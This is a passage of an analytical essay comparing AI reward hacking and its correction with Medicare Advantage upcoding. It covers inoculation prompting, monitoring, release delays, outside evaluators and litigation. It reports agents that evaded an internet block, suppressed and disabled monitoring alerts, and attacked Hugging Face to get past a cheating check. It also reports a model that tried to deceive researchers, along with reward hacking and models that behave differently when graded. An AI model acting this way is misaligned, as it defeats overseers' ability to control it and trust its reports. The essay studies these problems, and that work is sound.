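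*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that on September 20, an agent working on a training task that involved searching exploited a configuration error and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

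OpenAI now has a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. People could take much longer than that to decide to give the order, so it probably matters more that OpenAI's software now stops a job automatically when it detects internet access. Even 35 seconds is enough for 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI had work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mathematics, to do about 97 agent-hours of work.

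Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts involve gaming, and a monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest attempts. Of the 288 attempts it flags, 198 are honest. Penalizing every flagged attempt would mostly penalize honest work, so someone has to check the flagged attempts first. Training a model against an imperfect monitor can also teach it to conceal its misconduct, a danger that the forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* discusses.

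### Inoculation prompting

Developers who can't find every flaw in their tests can still try to stop gaming from leading to worse behaviour. In inoculation prompting, they add a line to the model's instructions during training that says the shortcut is allowed, so taking it is no longer disobedient. They leave the line out when people use the model. The idea is that a model rewarded for something it understands as cheating may come to see itself as a cheat and misbehave in other ways.

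Anthropic tested inoculation in its 2025 study of reward hacking in production training. Changing a single line of the instructions reduced the model's final misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still hacked its reward more than 99 percent of the time. Inoculation therefore makes the coding model less likely to lie or commit sabotage in addition to hacking its reward, but the model would still be unable to sort a new list.

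*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), a follow-up, found much the same benefit. Models that learned to reward hack without inoculation became more misaligned, while inoculated models scored about as well as those that had never learned to hack.

The researchers also used invented documents to try to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model seemed to learn this, as it expressed the belief much more often than the original model, even under adversarial questioning and in debate, and described its own hacks more favourably. But the documents did not protect it from becoming misaligned.

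This casts some doubt on the explanation based on how a model sees itself, because a model can express the right belief without getting the benefit. Another possible explanation is that the extra line teaches the model to associate hacking with that instruction, so less of the bad behaviour appears when the line is absent. In that case, the behaviour might return when a user's prompt resembles the training instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment behind such triggers. Developers who use inoculation should therefore test the model with prompts that resemble the training instruction as well as with ordinary ones.

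Inoculation would be useless in Medicare. If CMS announced that insurers may report illnesses nobody treats, they would report more of them.

### Deciding to look, and to wait

Someone at the developer has to decide to use these remedies and to hold a model back when they don't work. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that during research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees start using the model, it can access the internet, internal messages and source code, so its alignment matters more.

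OpenAI has several times delayed training or releasing a model. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

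The decision kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers but did not change the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Mowshowitz still warns users about reward hacking and work that goes beyond what they asked for. Waiting gives a developer time to correct a model, but the developer can still use that time badly or release the next model too soon.

OpenAI also wants to make such decisions less dependent on individual judgement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day OpenAI held back the model, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those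 for aviation or nuclear power.

### Outside evaluators and the courts

Outside evaluators can catch problems that a developer misses or would rather not find. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure workspace on its premises and procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI helped write the terms these groups work under, whereas an insurer that CMS selects for a RADV audit must hand over its records. METR's agreement for its Hugging Face investigation, for example, excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

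Governments can impose duties on developers without their consent. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The lawsuit calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and alleges that it knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem every major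 AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

No court has decided whether Bonta is right. If he wins, the order to change practices would probably matter more than the money. A RADV audit can estimate what an insurer earned from unsupported diagnoses, but it is hard to estimate how much OpenAI profited from testing a model in a poorly isolated sandbox.

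The lawsuit could also affect what developers choose to investigate. Boone notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that had not investigated would have had nothing to disclose. UnitedHealth similarly benefited from not checking some of its codes when the special master found too little proof that those codes were false. If lawsuits mainly punish developers for what they publish, developers may investigate less carefully or publish less. A law requiring them to investigate and report incidents would reduce this problem, provided someone checks that they comply.

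### Deterrence and retraining

| Question | Medicare Advantage | A trained AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What can the corrector change? | Payments, rules and penalties | The reward, the instructions and the model's parameters |
| Does the threat of a penalty work? | Yes, if it is likely and large enough | Only if the model acts on beliefs about its grader |
| What evidence is available? | Claims and medical records, often from people the insurer pays | Records of the model's actions, and copies to test again |
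| How long does correction take? | Often years | Seconds to stop a job, but days or longer to change the model |
| Who may resist? | Insurers, through lawsuits and lobbying | The developer, if correction costs it money |

The biggest difference is when a penalty works. A large fine can stop an insurer from adopting a practice that no insurer has tried yet, because the insurer's lawyers can read the law and estimate the risk. In training, a penalty changes the model only after the model has taken the penalized action.

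Suppose a model would try a dangerous trick once in a million attempts, and training consists of 1,000 updates with 64 attempts each. The trick has about a 94 percent chance of never coming up in training, in which case the penalty for it has no effect. If users then gave the model a billion tasks and the rate stayed the same, it would try the trick about a thousand times. Developers can make rare behaviour more common in training by designing situations that tempt the model, but they have to think of those situations first.

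A model that reasons about its grader can respond to the threat of a penalty, but not always as its developers would like. OpenAI's agents expected a check for cheating and attacked Hugging Face to learn how to get past it. An insurer's managers might also look for a way around a check, but they know a court can punish them for hiding evidence, whereas the model has no money to lose.

A fine for reward hacking has to work through the developer. It gives the developer a reason to repair its tests, monitor its models and delay releases, and those measures have to change the model's behaviour. The fine fails if the developer decides that paying it is cheaper than fixing the model, or tries to fix the model and doesn't know how.

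### Is an AI system easier to correct than an insurer?

The case for optimism is that developers can inspect and retrain their models. They can train one copy with an inoculation prompt and another without it, then compare the results. MedPAC can't run that kind of comparison on the same enrollee. Repairs can also take effect quickly. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after the September incident, whereas CMS has been trying since 2010 to settle how it extrapolates from audits. Insurers can also sue to block changes to their payments, which a model can't do when developers change its reward.

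However, gaming can also start quickly and go unnoticed, as it did for more than two months at OpenAI. The California lawsuit cites later OpenAI research that found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Developers can inspect a model's parameters, but billions of numbers are much harder to interpret than an email from a manager asking for more diagnoses.

Both sides of the argument face a measurement problem, because a developer needs some way to know that a correction worked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, each with limitations. If a model behaves well under all three because it recognises that someone is grading it, more training could improve the results without making the model more trustworthy.

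The optimists are mostly right that retraining can correct gaming that someone can check independently, such as the use of stored answers. Their case is much weaker when nobody can check the result, or when the model behaves differently under observation. Retraining then has limited use, because developers don't know what to correct or whether they have succeeded.

### When a developer is like CMS, and when it is like an insurer

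The developer also has to want to correct the system. When its coding model stores answers instead of sorting lists, the developer, like CMS, chose the measure and isn't getting what it wanted. Customers will also complain if the product doesn't work. Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to fix the faults that users notice.

The same developer can be in an insurer's position when it publishes the model's scores, because a high score attracts customers and investors even if it came from reward hacking. If a company could advertise GPT-5.4's time horizon as 13 hours instead of 6, it would benefit from the hacking, and a competitor that removed hacked results from its own scores would look worse. Customers who rely on the number would be in CMS's position, though most of them have no power to audit it.

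A developer has a reason to look for errors in a score if an inflated score would hurt it. If it benefits from the inflated score, it has a reason to stop looking once the score is good enough, much as an insurer gains from a chart review that only adds codes. Safety tests can create either incentive, because a developer needs accurate results if it wants to know whether a model is dangerous, but needs the model to pass if it wants to release it soon.

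OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though passing it would have been more profitable in the short run, so developers don't always put immediate revenue first. But California was investigating the company at the time and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, so it is hard to tell how much outside pressure influenced the decision. A company under less scrutiny might have passed the model, and outsiders could have found out only if someone independent had access to the model and was free to publish the result.
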